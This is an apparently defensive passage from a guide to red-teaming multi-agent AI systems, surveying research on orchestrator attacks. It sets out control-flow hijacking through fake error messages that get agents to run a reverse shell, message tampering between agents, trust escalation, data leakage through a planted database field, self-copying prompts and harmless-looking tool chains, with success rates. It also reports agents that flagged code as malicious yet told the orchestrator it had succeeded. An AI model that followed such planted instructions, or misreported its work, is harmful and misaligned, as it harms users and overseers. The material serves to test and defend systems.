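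Broad categories also inflate the coverage figure. The CSA guide's twelve categories contain 72 sub-tests, going by the summary's list. A team that ran one sub-test from each category could claim 100% coverage after running a sixth of the sub-tests. Some sub-tests also overlap. For example, abuse of trust relationships appears under both multi-agent exploitation and blast radius.

A coverage matrix gives a more accurate count because it pairs each attack class with a component of the system. The office assistant has an orchestrator, three sub-agents and a shared memory, so twelve classes make 60 pairs. The team can strike out some pairs with a stated reason, such as visual attacks on an agent that never looks at a screen. If each test counts only at the component where the attacker's text enters, the supplier-tool attack fills only the pair of supply chain and file agent. The team can record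 the attack's other labels for searching without adding them to the total.

A catalogue may also list categories of attack that nobody has a test for. MITRE (2026) reports that its project to script realistic attacks on AI systems began with scenarios that included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. Chatbots are a reasonable place to start, but they have no sub-agents, so those scenarios can't test whether a sub-agent's report could mislead an orchestrator.

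### Where the research is concentrated

The table shows how many papers Chu assigned to each cell of his grid. An asterisk marks a cell that none of the defences he surveyed is claimed to cover.

| Layer | T1: same call | T2: same session | T3: later session | T4: no session limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | 13 | 9* | 4* | 6* |
| Reasoning | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
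| Tool execution | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3* |
| Coordination between agents | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1* |
| Ecosystem | 8 | 3 | 1* | 0* |
| Governance | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Coverage is thin where the two slowest time classes meet the bottom three layers in the table, which Chu treats as the upper layers of the stack. These six cells make up 21% of the 28-cell grid but hold only 9 of the 144 assignments (6.3%), compared with about 31 if assignments were spread evenly. The count of 9 also overstates the coverage, because two of the three papers in the slowest governance cell also appear under reasoning and are mainly about model training.

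This corner, which Chu treats as a gap in its own right, seems sparse because researchers have written little about the upper layers and little about slow attacks, not because they avoid the combination. Of the 144 assignments, 38 are in the three upper layers and 39 are in the two slow classes. If a paper's layer had no bearing on its time class, the corner would contain about 10.3 assignments (38 × 39 / 144), which is close to the 9 it does contain.

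The coordination row matters most for orchestrators. It holds 15 assignments, about a tenth of the total, and 11 of them concern attacks that finish within one session. Hardly any papers study the delayed effects of a corrupted sub-agent.

### Defences and benchmarks

Seven cells in the survey have no defences. Chu writes that three of the seven contain documented attacks, but by his own counts six contain papers. The only cell with neither papers nor defences covers the slowest attacks on the ecosystem.

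Some of the empty cells depend on how he labels defences. He records safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, as protection only within a single call, so his table shows no defence for the foundation model against attacks that last a whole session. A model that refuses harmful requests at the start of a session will presumably refuse some later on too, so the empty cell understates the model's protection.

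The survey covers published papers, but companies also use defences from other sources, such as vendor advice. Microsoft recommends pinning the version of every external tool definition and watching for changes, and giving each agent a cryptographic identity that the orchestrator can check. But such advice doesn't show that a defence works. MITRE's catalogue of countermeasures, D3FEND, links them to attacks through "artifacts", the files, messages and other objects that both involve. It has not yet defined any artifacts for tool poisoning or tool data poisoning.

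Chu also examined ten benchmarks for agents, published between 2023 and 2025, and found that none tests the two slowest classes. AgentDojo, a widely used suite of prompt-injection tests, runs each attack in a single session. Only Colosseum tests coordination, and it focuses on collusion between agents. None would detect an attack in which someone plants an account number in memory this month and the payments agent uses it next month.

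The finding holds for those ten benchmarks, but it is narrower than Chu's conclusion that progress against slow attacks is unmeasurable. His survey also describes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of eight ways to hide a trigger in a model's weights, and he classes hidden triggers as T4. He may have left it out of the ten because it tests models and his list covers benchmarks for agents. The ten also leave out Agent-SafetyBench, which has 2,000 test cases in 349 simulated environments. His search ended in April 2026, so the finding doesn't cover newer benchmarks.

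Individual researchers do measure slow attacks. Chu reports that A-MemGuard, a defence that accepts a new memory only when several sources agree, stopped more than 95% of attacks in its developers' tests and reduced throughput by about 15%. Without a shared benchmark of slow attacks, nobody can fairly compare these results with those of other defences. Chu suggests that such a benchmark should include at least five session changes between the planting of an attack and its effect.

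### Can a control at one layer catch an attack at another?

Chu states as a theorem his claim that a defence reading only one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For such a defence *d* and attack *a*:

Pr(*d* raises an alert during *a*) = Pr(*d* raises an alert with no attack)

The attack leaves the content of the defence's own layer unchanged in distribution, so *d* has no basis for reacting differently.

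The mathematics is correct, but the condition excludes nearly every attack that does damage. For example, a control that reads only tool calls cannot detect a false account number while it sits in the office assistant's memory. But when the payments agent uses the number, the attack changes a tool call, and a check of account numbers at the tool layer can stop the payment. The number also probably reached memory through an email that the mail tool returned, so a filter on tool outputs could have caught it earlier.

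Chu states that the theorem does not cover defences that read several layers or attacks whose content spans them. He also writes that dangerous attacks often cross layers, so the theorem does not cover many of the attacks he worries about. His recommended defence against indirect prompt injection includes human confirmation of irreversible actions, a control that can work wherever the attack began.

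The theorem gives testers a reason to record which boundary each control monitors. If a filter at the mail boundary stops every malicious email, that result provides no evidence about text that enters through the supplier-lookup tool, so the team needs to run the attack again through that tool.

### How little work there is on orchestrators

A second survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), started instead from research on training teams of agents and reached a similar result. An orchestration trace records a team's work as a graph of events, such as starting a sub-agent, handing it a task, calling a tool, returning a result and deciding to stop.

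Zhang sorts eight kinds of attack by the part of the trace they affect. Most of the published attacks target messages or tools. Attacks on the orchestrator and on agents' roles are "barely studied in our pool", and Zhang found no public documentation of sub-agents escaping their isolated environments.

The entry closest to the supplier-tool attack is orchestrator misdirection, in which a poisoned summary makes the orchestrator start the wrong sub-agent or send a task to the wrong place. Zhang reports that TAMAS, a safety benchmark for multi-agent systems, contains examples of misdirection, but TAMAS is not among Chu's ten. Zhang found no published method for training an orchestrator to resist misdirection.

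Scale may be another gap. Moonshot reports that its Kimi K2.6 system can coordinate up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps, and Zhang found no open benchmark with traces of that length. Most orchestrators are probably much smaller, but a test with three agents may not show how an error spreads among 300.

The survey is weak evidence about security research as a whole. One person chose its 84 entries to cover reinforcement learning for agent teams, and half are training methods. Zhang warns against reading the counts as estimates for the field. A selection made this way would contain few attacks on orchestrators even if security researchers had published many.

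Chu searched specifically for security papers and still found only 15 assignments in the coordination layer. The two searches had very different aims and both found little, which makes it more likely that published research on orchestrator attacks is sparse. Neither search shows how much unpublished testing companies have done.

### Few papers and high risk

A thin cell can mean that researchers have neglected a danger, or that the danger is small because attackers have easier options.

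Chu favours the first reading. He calls the threats in the sparse corner the most severe and says that more severe threats get less research. But the grid counts papers and doesn't measure damage. He argues partly that these attacks take longest to detect, which follows from how he defined the slow classes. An attack that stays hidden for a month may do less harm than one that empties an account in a minute.

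Microsoft's engagements provide a partial check because they don't depend on what researchers chose to publish. Its testers frequently saw memory poisoning, often combined with an injection through outside content. One successful injection was enough because the agent carried the instructions into later sessions. Chu's grid has only six assignments for such attacks, so an attack can have a small literature and still work often on deployed systems.

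The evidence on orchestrators is weaker. Microsoft added Inter-Agent Trust Escalation to its taxonomy and tells red teams to test for it, but didn't rank it among the frequent failures in its published summary of findings. OWASP named no incident for insecure communication between agents. Wicaksono and colleagues attacked handoffs in the laboratory, but their results don't show how often real attackers do so.

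Whether an orchestrator is worth testing therefore depends mostly on what it can do. In the office assistant, the payments agent accepts the orchestrator's orders, so a false "check complete" could be enough to send money to a fraudster. An orchestrator that only arranges search results deserves less attention, even if there are few papers about it. Injection through outside content was still the most reliable way into the systems Microsoft tested. A team with limited time could start there, then check whether the orchestrator acts on each successful injection.

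## Attacks on the orchestrator and between agents

When a sub-agent reads a malicious file or email, its report can carry the attack to the orchestrator and from there to agents with more power. Researchers have described four main kinds of attack on this communication between agents.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What passes between agents | Missing check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
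| Control-flow hijacking | A file or web page that a sub-agent reads | A false error message | Did the error come from the software or from the file? | The orchestrator calls an agent that the task didn't need |
| Altered messages | The channel to one agent | A message with new instructions | Did the sender write this? | Wrong answers, added code or a refusal to work |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A sub-agent with few permissions, or text that it repeats | A claim of permission | Does the requester have that permission? | A powerful agent acts for the attacker |
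| Data leakage and self-copying prompts | One database record, email or web page | Private data, with instructions to send it on | Did the user ask for this data to leave? | An outsider receives the data, or more agents start working for the attacker |

### Control-flow hijacking

A useful orchestrator reacts to trouble. If a sub-agent reports that it can't open a file, the orchestrator looks for another agent that can. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, turned this habit into an attack. They distinguish the data that agents produce, such as the text of a file, from the metadata that guides the orchestrator, such as status reports and error messages. Their attack disguises data as metadata:

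1. The user asks the system to show what is in a file, perhaps a saved email attachment.
2. The orchestrator passes the request to a file agent.
3. The file's text imitates an error message. It claims that access is denied and that the file must run as a program before anyone can read it. The rest of the file is the attacker's code.
4. The file agent reports the "error".
5. The orchestrator tells a code agent to run the file.

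The file agent did its job, and the attacker never addressed the orchestrator. But no part of the system checked whether the error came from the computer or from inside the file.

In most tests the code opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets the attacker run commands on it. The researchers attacked three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They tried three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. In the main test, a web page led the system to download the malicious file. The table shows how often the system then ran the code.

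| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI, default | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper summarises these results as averages of 45% to 64%, but its averages for AutoGen don't match its rates for each model. For example, the four Selector rates average about 70%, while the paper gives 64%. The individual rates are probably safer to use.

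In the Round-Robin row, agents take turns in a fixed order, so a false error can't change which agent comes next. Surprisingly, the attack still worked at least as well as it did under a real orchestrator in most cases. Agents can see part of what the others have done, so the code agent presumably acted on the text when its turn came. A fixed order therefore doesn't protect against the attack if one of the agents can run code.

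Triedman and colleagues regard control-flow hijacking as different from indirect prompt injection. They tried three older injection templates on the same systems, and these almost never worked (0% to 1%). But their false error message is also an indirect injection by the usual definition, because it is text in a file that tells an agent what to do. Other researchers also had more success with plain injections. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 300 attacks on multi-agent systems, reports an average success rate of 27% against the same Magentic-One orchestrator. Its attacks were easier to carry out, since the agents already had a harmful tool to call and didn't need to run a reverse shell. It seems fair to conclude that an injection works much more often when it looks like an error message, but not that other injections are harmless.

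Refusals by individual agents gave little protection. When a user asked for malicious code directly, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never carried out the request, yet the hijacking attack succeeded on GPT-4o systems in 58% to 90% of runs. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write a reverse shell. The file agent then wrote one, with a comment warning people not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told the agent to run it. A tester should check whether a refusal or warning reaches the orchestrator, and how the orchestrator responds.

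One defence is to separate data from control. In the office assistant, the mail agent could return a form with fixed fields for the supplier, amount and account number, and ordinary code could set a status of "read" or "failed". If the orchestrator chose the next agent from the status alone, an error message inside an invoice could not make it call a code agent. A false account number in the right field would still get through, so the payment check would still be needed.

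Triedman and colleagues list several existing defences against injection that might help, including separate channels for instructions and data, and a checker that compares each tool call with the user's task, but they tested none of them. They also warn that a strict defence could block the flexible behaviour that makes these systems useful. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a paper on how an agent's identity can sway an orchestrator, cites a 2026 follow-up, *Breaking and fixing defenses against control flow hijacking in multi-agent systems*. The follow-up's title suggests that at least some early defences failed.

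### Altered messages

An attacker who can reach the channel between two agents can manipulate one of them without a malicious file. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker runs a language model that reads every message addressed to one victim agent, sends that agent instructions suited to its role, and revises each new instruction based on how the conversation develops.

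The attacker has no access to any other agent, tool or channel. The attacker knows the system's task, but not which models it uses or how the agents are connected. The victim agent cannot tell that its instructions did not come from a fellow agent.

The researchers gave the attacker two kinds of goal. The first was to make the system produce a specific false output. On multiple-choice questions in biology and physics, the system had to move its answer four letters forward, for example from A to E. On programming tasks, it had to add a function that was called a safety check but scanned the user's folders. The second goal was denial of service, in which the system refused to do the task.

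They built systems from GPT-4o agents in two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, with four communication structures:

- **Chain:** three agents pass messages in one direction, and the last gives the answer.
- **Tree:** four "child" agents discuss the task in pairs and report to two "parents", which agree on the answer.
- **Complete:** three agents can all talk to each other, and a separate model judges the discussion.
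- **Random:** four agents have connections that change with each task, again with a judge.

The victim was the second agent in every structure except the tree, where it was a child. The table gives the range of success rates across both frameworks and the relevant tasks.

| Structure | Changed answer | Added code | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 77.4–93.1% | 95.2–98.5% | 84.5–99.3% |
| Tree | 40.7–52.3% | 90.4–94.7% | 69.5–93.7% |
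| Complete | 43.9–72.6% | 92.4–96.3% | 74.8–97.1% |
| Random | 40.8–61.2% | 73.1–82.6% | 63.8–96.3% |

The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in 50 of the 64 settings. Chains did worst in 12 of the 16 comparisons between structures. In the other four, the complete structure did worse by at most 2.2 percentage points.

Chains are weak because the first agent's work reaches the third only through the victim. The third agent has nothing to compare the victim's message with, and it can't send a question back. In a complete structure, the other agents can object to a wrong answer, and the judge sees their objections. Their objections help much less against added code, because the program still works with the extra function and the other agents have little reason to object.

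But part of the difference may come from the victim's position. When He and colleagues attacked the third agent in the complete structure instead of the second, the success rate for changed biology answers in AutoGen rose from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly higher than the chain's 93.1%. In the tree, attacking a parent instead of a child raised the rate from 40.7% to 67.4%. Whether other agents can still respond after the victim speaks apparently matters a great deal. The structures also differed in size, so the table can't isolate the effect of shape.

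Persuasive wording also made attacks more successful. In the complete structure, again on biology questions in AutoGen, the least persuasive version succeeded 13.6% of the time and the most persuasive 43.9%. A team that tests only one unpersuasive message could easily conclude that its system is safe.

The attack worked more often on MetaGPT than on ChatDev, two existing programming systems. MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain from product manager to engineer, added the attacker's code in 76% to 100% of cases, wherever the attacker intervened. In ChatDev, the attack never worked on the two agents with executive roles, but worked 45% to 69% of the time on the chief technology officer and the programmer. He et al. note that ChatDev specifies a goal and an output for each phase, which restricts what agents can usefully say. The executives also take no direct part in writing code, but neither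 does MetaGPT's product manager, so the restrictions probably explain some of ChatDev's resistance.

The study tested no defence. A standard remedy for altered messages is a cryptographic signature, which lets the recipient check who wrote a message and whether anyone has changed it. This should stop an attacker who can only intercept messages, but it can't stop an agent that has accepted false information from passing it on, because the agent will sign whatever it sends.

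The priority of this test depends on where the agents run. Messages between companies or servers cross networks that an attacker might reach. If the office assistant runs on a single server, anyone who can rewrite its internal messages has probably already broken into that server and may have easier ways to steal €480.

### Does a central orchestrator help?

Kavathekar and colleagues used a wider range of attacks to compare communication structures. They tested ten models in five fields, including finance and healthcare, and ran 50 cases of each attack on each model. In AutoGen, they used a central orchestrator (Magentic-One), a fixed sequence of agents, and a "swarm" in which each agent chooses which one goes next. The figures below are average attack success rates, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

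| Attack | Central orchestrator | Fixed sequence | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| User falsely claims authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent sabotages the work | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Several agents collude | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Agents contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |

The orchestrator seems to help most against indirect injection, but systems with the central orchestrator refused only about 4% of these attacks. In another 69% of cases, they tried to do what the attacker wanted and failed. A more capable model might succeed in many of those cases.

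The low rates for collusion also warrant caution. The range is 2% to 16% in the paper's text but 0% to 34% in its detailed results. Several attacks counted as failures even though one colluding agent had completed its part of the harmful task.

The advantage of a central orchestrator almost disappeared in a different framework, Crew AI, where the average safety score was 37.1% with an orchestrator and 36.0% with a fixed sequence. Kavathekar and colleagues point out that an orchestrator is a single point of failure, because every agent below it follows its decisions. Neither study gives a company much reason to choose an architecture for security alone.

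### Inter-agent trust escalation

An attacker who controls a sub-agent without permission to make payments can use it to send the orchestrator a false message that finance has approved one. If the orchestrator accepts the message, it can instruct the payments agent, which does have permission, to make the payment. The attacker can then use the payments agent's permissions without controlling that agent.

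Triedman and colleagues connect this kind of failure to the confused deputy, a problem that Norm Hardy described in 1988. Hardy's deputy was a compiler with permission to write in a system folder, which held its usage statistics and also the billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user chose the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

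The compiler held permissions from two sources and had no way to determine which ones to use for a request. An orchestrator is in a similar position because it has its own authority to command agents and receives requests that come from users, sub-agents and strangers' emails.

Chu notes that a compromised sub-agent can exploit the trust between agents by sending instructions up to the orchestrator. The sub-agent passes the instructions on in its normal reports, so the attacker doesn't need access to the channels between agents.

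In a test described in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), one agent asked another, which had access to a computer's command line, to run a malicious command. Every model in the study ran it. The request was enough, so the attacker didn't need to trick the agent that ran the command. The system kept answering the user's questions correctly, so the user would have seen nothing wrong. This 100% rate counts models, so it doesn't show how often a given model would comply over many attempts.

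In *TAMAS*, attacks in which the user falsely claimed authority, for example by saying that an administrator had asked for something, succeeded about 80% of the time in all three AutoGen structures. The claim came from the user rather than a sub-agent, but the same check was missing.

A newer study, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), found lower rates. It sorts 14 attack methods into four categories and tests them on a six-agent system. Attacks that spread by manipulating the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time. In one of them, a compromised agent's answer corrupts the way the orchestrator combines results, so the final answer is wrong even if the other agents did good work. The paper rates this category as the most harmful per successful attack, because one compromised agent makes the whole system fail.

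Verified identity is the most commonly proposed defence. A2A is a protocol that lets agents exchange tasks without a central orchestrator. According to *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), A2A frameworks lack a validation system, which makes malicious instructions from other agents extremely difficult to detect. An agent or tool could also register under a misleading name. Microsoft advises giving each agent a cryptographic identity, which would address this kind of impersonation.

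But verifying identity only establishes who sent a request. In the invoice fraud, the orchestrator does send the payment order, so its signature would be valid. The payments agent also has to check whose authority the order relies on. One solution is to attach the original user's permissions to every request and have ordinary code check them before a tool runs. The compiler could not have overwritten the billing file if the operating system had checked the user's rights as well as the compiler's.

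None of these studies tested verified identity as a defence, but one 2026 experiment built a system that checked the user's permissions this way, and attackers still got data out of it.

### Data leakage through an orchestrator

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a personnel system with an orchestrator and two sub-agents. The SQL agent turned questions into database queries, and the other sub-agent sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers. The SQL agent could read the private table only while a user with the right permissions was using the system. When anyone else was using it, the agent couldn't even tell that the table existed.

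The attacker in the study had no such permissions, so attacking the system directly was useless. The attacker instead left a trap for someone who did:

1. The attacker puts instructions in a text field of the public table. A junior employee might be able to edit this table, or a customer's complaint might end up in it automatically.
2. A user with access to private data asks a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in.
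3. The SQL agent reads the planted text and retrieves the social security numbers.
4. Its answer tells the orchestrator to send them to an email address.
5. The orchestrator passes this to the email agent, which sends them to the attacker.

Every permission check is correct, since the user is allowed to see the numbers and the email agent is allowed to send email. But none of the checks cover whether the user wanted the numbers sent outside the company.

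The researchers wrote two versions of each of ten attacks, one where the attacker knew how the private table was organised and one where the attacker didn't. They tested each model 3,000 times, with databases of three sizes. An attack counted as successful only if the correct data reached the correct address. The table shows the average number of user queries it took to produce one leak.

| Model | Attacker knows the table | Attacker doesn't know it |
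|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no leak | No leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak | No leak |

Hiding the layout of the database made leaks rarer but did not prevent them. The size of the database made no consistent difference.

However, Claude Sonnet 4 did leak data in another version of the system, which had no email agent and in which the attacker asked for the private data to be written to the public table. It leaked once in about 78 queries with the smallest database, and once in 450 to 500 with the larger ones. Testing only the email attack would have missed this weakness. Naik and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have made it less likely to send data to unfamiliar email addresses, but they did not test this.

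A strong orchestrator also didn't make up for a weak sub-agent. When Claude Sonnet 4 directed sub-agents that ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a leak took 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the malicious instruction in its report, and the orchestrator no longer detected anything suspicious. With the models swapped, leaks never happened in most settings and took at least 84 queries in the rest. This result comes from only one pair of models, but it suggests that companies, which often use cheaper models for sub-agents, should test those models at least as carefully as the orchestrator.

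Naik and colleagues warn that even a leak rate of one in 500 queries could expose a company of 100 people within five days. The estimate assumes that everyone makes one query a day, each query reads the planted text, and everyone has access to the private data. In most companies only a few people would have that access, so the leak would take longer. But the attacker can wait, because the planted text stays in the database until somebody removes it.

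Users might notice the attack first, because answers to harmless questions can get worse too. With the medium database and the better-informed attacker, GPT-4.1 answered 98% of harmless questions correctly without an attack and 63% with one. A sudden run of strange answers about Mark's department would be worth investigating.

The paper recommends cleaning data before it enters the database, monitoring messages before and after every exchange between agents, and alerting a person to anything suspicious, but it doesn't test these measures. The paraphrasing result is a reason to monitor both sides of each exchange, because a filter that checks only the sub-agent's report may receive a harmless summary of a malicious instruction.

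### Prompts that copy themselves

The *OMNI-LEAK* attack relies on each agent passing along the right instruction. A prompt can make this more likely by telling every agent that reads it to repeat it. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes such a prompt as having four parts. One tells the agent to abandon its original task. Another gives each agent a job based on its tools. A third is a space for data that agents fill in as the prompt passes between them, and the last tells the agent to copy the whole prompt into its output.

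In a data theft attack, for example, a web-reading agent picks up the attacker's prompt from a page and repeats it. A database agent adds private records to the prompt and passes it on. A coding agent then writes a program that sends the records to the attacker. If the attack is meant to show the user a scam or a malicious link, the last agent leaves the prompt out of its answer, so the user sees only the scam or link.

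Lee and Tiwari tested this on systems running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Success rates were about 20% lower when agents could see only messages from the agents before them than when all agents shared a full history. But in the limited setting, an ordinary injection without the copying instruction had trouble getting past the second agent, and copying was the only method they found that reliably reached more agents.

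However, the ordinary injection was more successful than the self-replicating one at stealing data in systems where more than three agents all shared a full history. The agents could already see the malicious text, so having to copy it only added a step they could get wrong.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a small town of agents that met in random pairs and talked. One infected agent infected a whole town of ten in about five rounds of conversation, and a town of 50 in about eleven. The prompt spread this far only because it also made the agents' memory system rate it as highly important. Without that trick, the infection died out after about three rounds. Chu describes a much larger experiment in which a single image, passed from agent to agent, jailbroke over a million of them, getting them to ignore their safety training.

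These simulations show how fast a prompt could spread among agents that all talk to one another and use similar models. An orchestrator with three sub-agents has far fewer paths for a prompt to spread along. In the office assistant, a self-copying prompt in an invoice would need to copy itself only twice to get from the mail agent through the orchestrator to the payments agent.

Unlike the other studies of attacks between agents discussed so far, *Prompt Infection* includes a test of defences. Its own proposal, LLM tagging, puts the sending agent's name in front of each message, so the next agent can tell that the text didn't come from the user. Tagging alone reduced the attack's success rate by only 5%. The results were much better when the researchers combined it with other measures:

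- Marking, which inserts a special symbol to distinguish agents' text from users' text, stopped every attack in combination with tagging.
- An added instruction never to change the user's request let 3% of attacks through in combination with tagging.
- Repeating the user's request around each agent's message (the "sandwich" defence) let 16% through in combination with tagging.

Marking alone also stopped every attack at first, but after the researchers changed the prompt to disguise the symbol, 76% succeeded. It isn't clear that they made a similar effort against marking and tagging together, so a determined attacker may be able to do better than the 0% they reported. They acknowledge that they wrote their attacks by hand and that automatically generated prompts can defeat such defences. Like other ways of marking text as data, a tag can only make an attack less likely.

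### Older models and newer attacks

Newer models have replaced the ones in the main experiments. Lee and Tiwari used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Triedman and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and He and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o. The ten models in *TAMAS* include GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.1. Even *OMNI-LEAK*, published in February 2026, tested models from 2025. *OMNI-LEAK* and *Beyond Single-Model Injection* developed their own attacks instead of repeating the older ones, so their results can't show whether the older attacks still work.

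There is some evidence that stronger models are better at resisting attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 often identified the planted text in *OMNI-LEAK* as suspicious. In He and colleagues' experiments, systems with stronger models were harder to manipulate, but an attacker with a stronger model also did better.

But a weak model can look safe because it is bad at carrying out the attack. In Lee and Tiwari's tests, GPT-3.5 seemed to resist infection better than GPT-4o. In the failed attacks, GPT-4o had usually ignored the malicious prompt, while GPT-3.5 had more often copied it incorrectly or made some other mistake. In Triedman and colleagues' data-theft tests on Crew AI, success rates were generally higher with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with GPT-4o-mini, probably because the attack took several steps and GPT-4o was better at completing them.

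The percentages in these studies are therefore a poor guide to a current system, and could be too high or too low, but the attacks are still useful starting points for tests. *ACIArena* (2026), a benchmark for injections that spread from agent to agent, organises such tests by where the attack enters, for example through an agent's instructions, memory or tool descriptions. It also separates attacks that make the system do something harmful from those that stop it working. For the office assistant, a payment to a fraudster would be an example of the first kind, and an invoice that never gets paid an example of the second.

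## Attacks that need several steps

In the office assistant, the file agent is allowed to read the files in the shared folders, and the orchestrator to summarise them. Suppose the mail agent is also allowed to send email. Employees need all three permissions for ordinary work. But a hidden instruction in an invoice could lead the assistant to read the salary review, summarise it and email the summary to the "supplier", and the rules would allow each step.

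A check on each action covers which agent is acting, which tool it is using, and what it is acting on. When the mail agent sends the summary, the check covers only an agent with permission to send mail, a familiar address and a few lines of text. The text doesn't show that it came from the salary review, because the orchestrator paraphrased it. Chu calls such attacks emergent because the harm comes from combining authorised actions.

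A control that catches this kind of attack must carry information from one step to the next. For example, ordinary code could label the file's contents as confidential, copy the label to anything the orchestrator writes after reading them, and stop labelled text from leaving the company. The drawback is that labels spread, so after reading one confidential file, the orchestrator might be unable to confirm a delivery date with a supplier.

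### The arithmetic of a chain

An attack chain works only if every step works. Its success rate is the product of the steps' conditional rates, where each rate counts only the attempts in which all the earlier steps succeeded. For steps A to D:

Pr(chain) = Pr(A) × Pr(B, given A) × Pr(C, given A and B) × Pr(D, given A, B and C)

With invented success rates of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5 for the four steps of the salary attack, the probability that the whole attack succeeds is 0.252, or about one attempt in four. The table shows how much a defender gains by strengthening the defense at one step while the other rates stay the same.

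| Step | Success rate | Chain if the fix takes off 0.1 | Chain if the fix brings the rate down to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mail agent passes on the hidden instruction | 0.8 | 22.1% | 9.5% |
| B. Orchestrator asks for the salary file | 0.7 | 21.6% | 10.8% |
| C. File agent returns the contents | 0.9 | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| D. Mail agent sends the summary outside | 0.5 | 20.2% | 15.1% |

A fix that lowers a step's success rate by a fixed amount helps most at step D, where the attack fails most often, while one that lowers it to a fixed level helps most at step C, where the attack almost always works. Halving the success rate of any of the four steps halves that of the whole attack, and completely blocking any step stops the attack. A company that can reliably block email to unapproved addresses should probably do that first, even though step D has the lowest rate.

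Testers often measure each step separately, starting each test with the earlier steps already in place. Multiplying the steps' success rates can give the wrong rate for the whole chain because the steps may depend on each other. Suppose two steps each succeed with half of a team's attack texts. The product is 25%, but the chain works 50% of the time if the same texts succeed at both steps, and never if different texts succeed at each. For the four rates above, the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. The upper limit is the lowest of the four rates, and the lower limit is zero because the four failure rates add up to more than 100%.

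An early step can also change the system so that later steps become easier. The only reliable way to measure a chain's success rate is to run the whole chain, although measuring each step separately still helps find where it breaks.

### Chains of harmless tool calls

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) studies sequential tool attack chaining, in which every tool call except the last looks harmless. In one example, the attacker asks an agent to compress an important document into a ZIP archive to save space, then to delete the original because the archive contains everything. Finally, the attacker says the disk is nearly full and asks the agent to delete all ZIP files, which destroys the only remaining copy.

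The attacker in this study can talk to the agent directly and knows its tools and data, but not its system prompt or the model's weights. The researchers used language models to plan chains of two to six tool calls, run them in a simulated environment to check that they worked, and write an innocent-sounding request for each call. The agent under test then received a record of the earlier requests and calls, as if it had already carried them out. An attacking model had up to three turns to get the agent to make the final call.

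The attack succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across 483 chains and eight agents. Its success rate was above 90% for every agent except one based on Magistral Small (77.8%), which sometimes wasn't capable enough to complete the task.

Because the history was artificial, 91.2% is the success rate of the last step, given that all the earlier steps had worked. If an agent completed each of three earlier steps 90% of the time, the whole chain would succeed about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.912). The drop may be smaller in practice, since most agents would do these harmless chores, but Li and colleagues did not measure it. The 91.2% figure does apply to an attacker who can forge such a history, which they point out is possible after hijacking an account or where a system accepts old message logs.

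The final request often worked without any history. In a comparison of 390 cases, a single prompt with the same goal succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. Extra attempts probably explain part of the difference, because in the main test the success rate against GPT-4.1 rose from 87.4% on the first turn to 93.4% by the third.

Success rates were much lower when GPT-4.1 used real file and browser tools through MCP and the attacker saw only the tool descriptions. On 32 tasks, the full method succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% when the attacking model improvised without a prepared chain. The difference is about seven tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, these conditions are closer to what an outsider would face. Another limitation is that GPT-4.1 both planned the chains and judged whether they had succeeded. The researchers left checks by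 humans or other models for later.

Li and colleagues also tested extra instructions to the agent as a defence. Telling GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits across the whole conversation reduced first-turn attack success from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third turn the rate had risen to 86.7%. Telling it to summarise the user's overall intent left the final rate at 87.0%. Guidelines drawn from earlier attacks on the same environments gave the best result, 78.1%.

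Asking a model to think about the whole sequence gave little lasting protection. The study did not test monitors outside the model, such as a program that compares the files before and after each action. To stop the ZIP attack, that program would only need to detect that the agent was about to delete the last copy.

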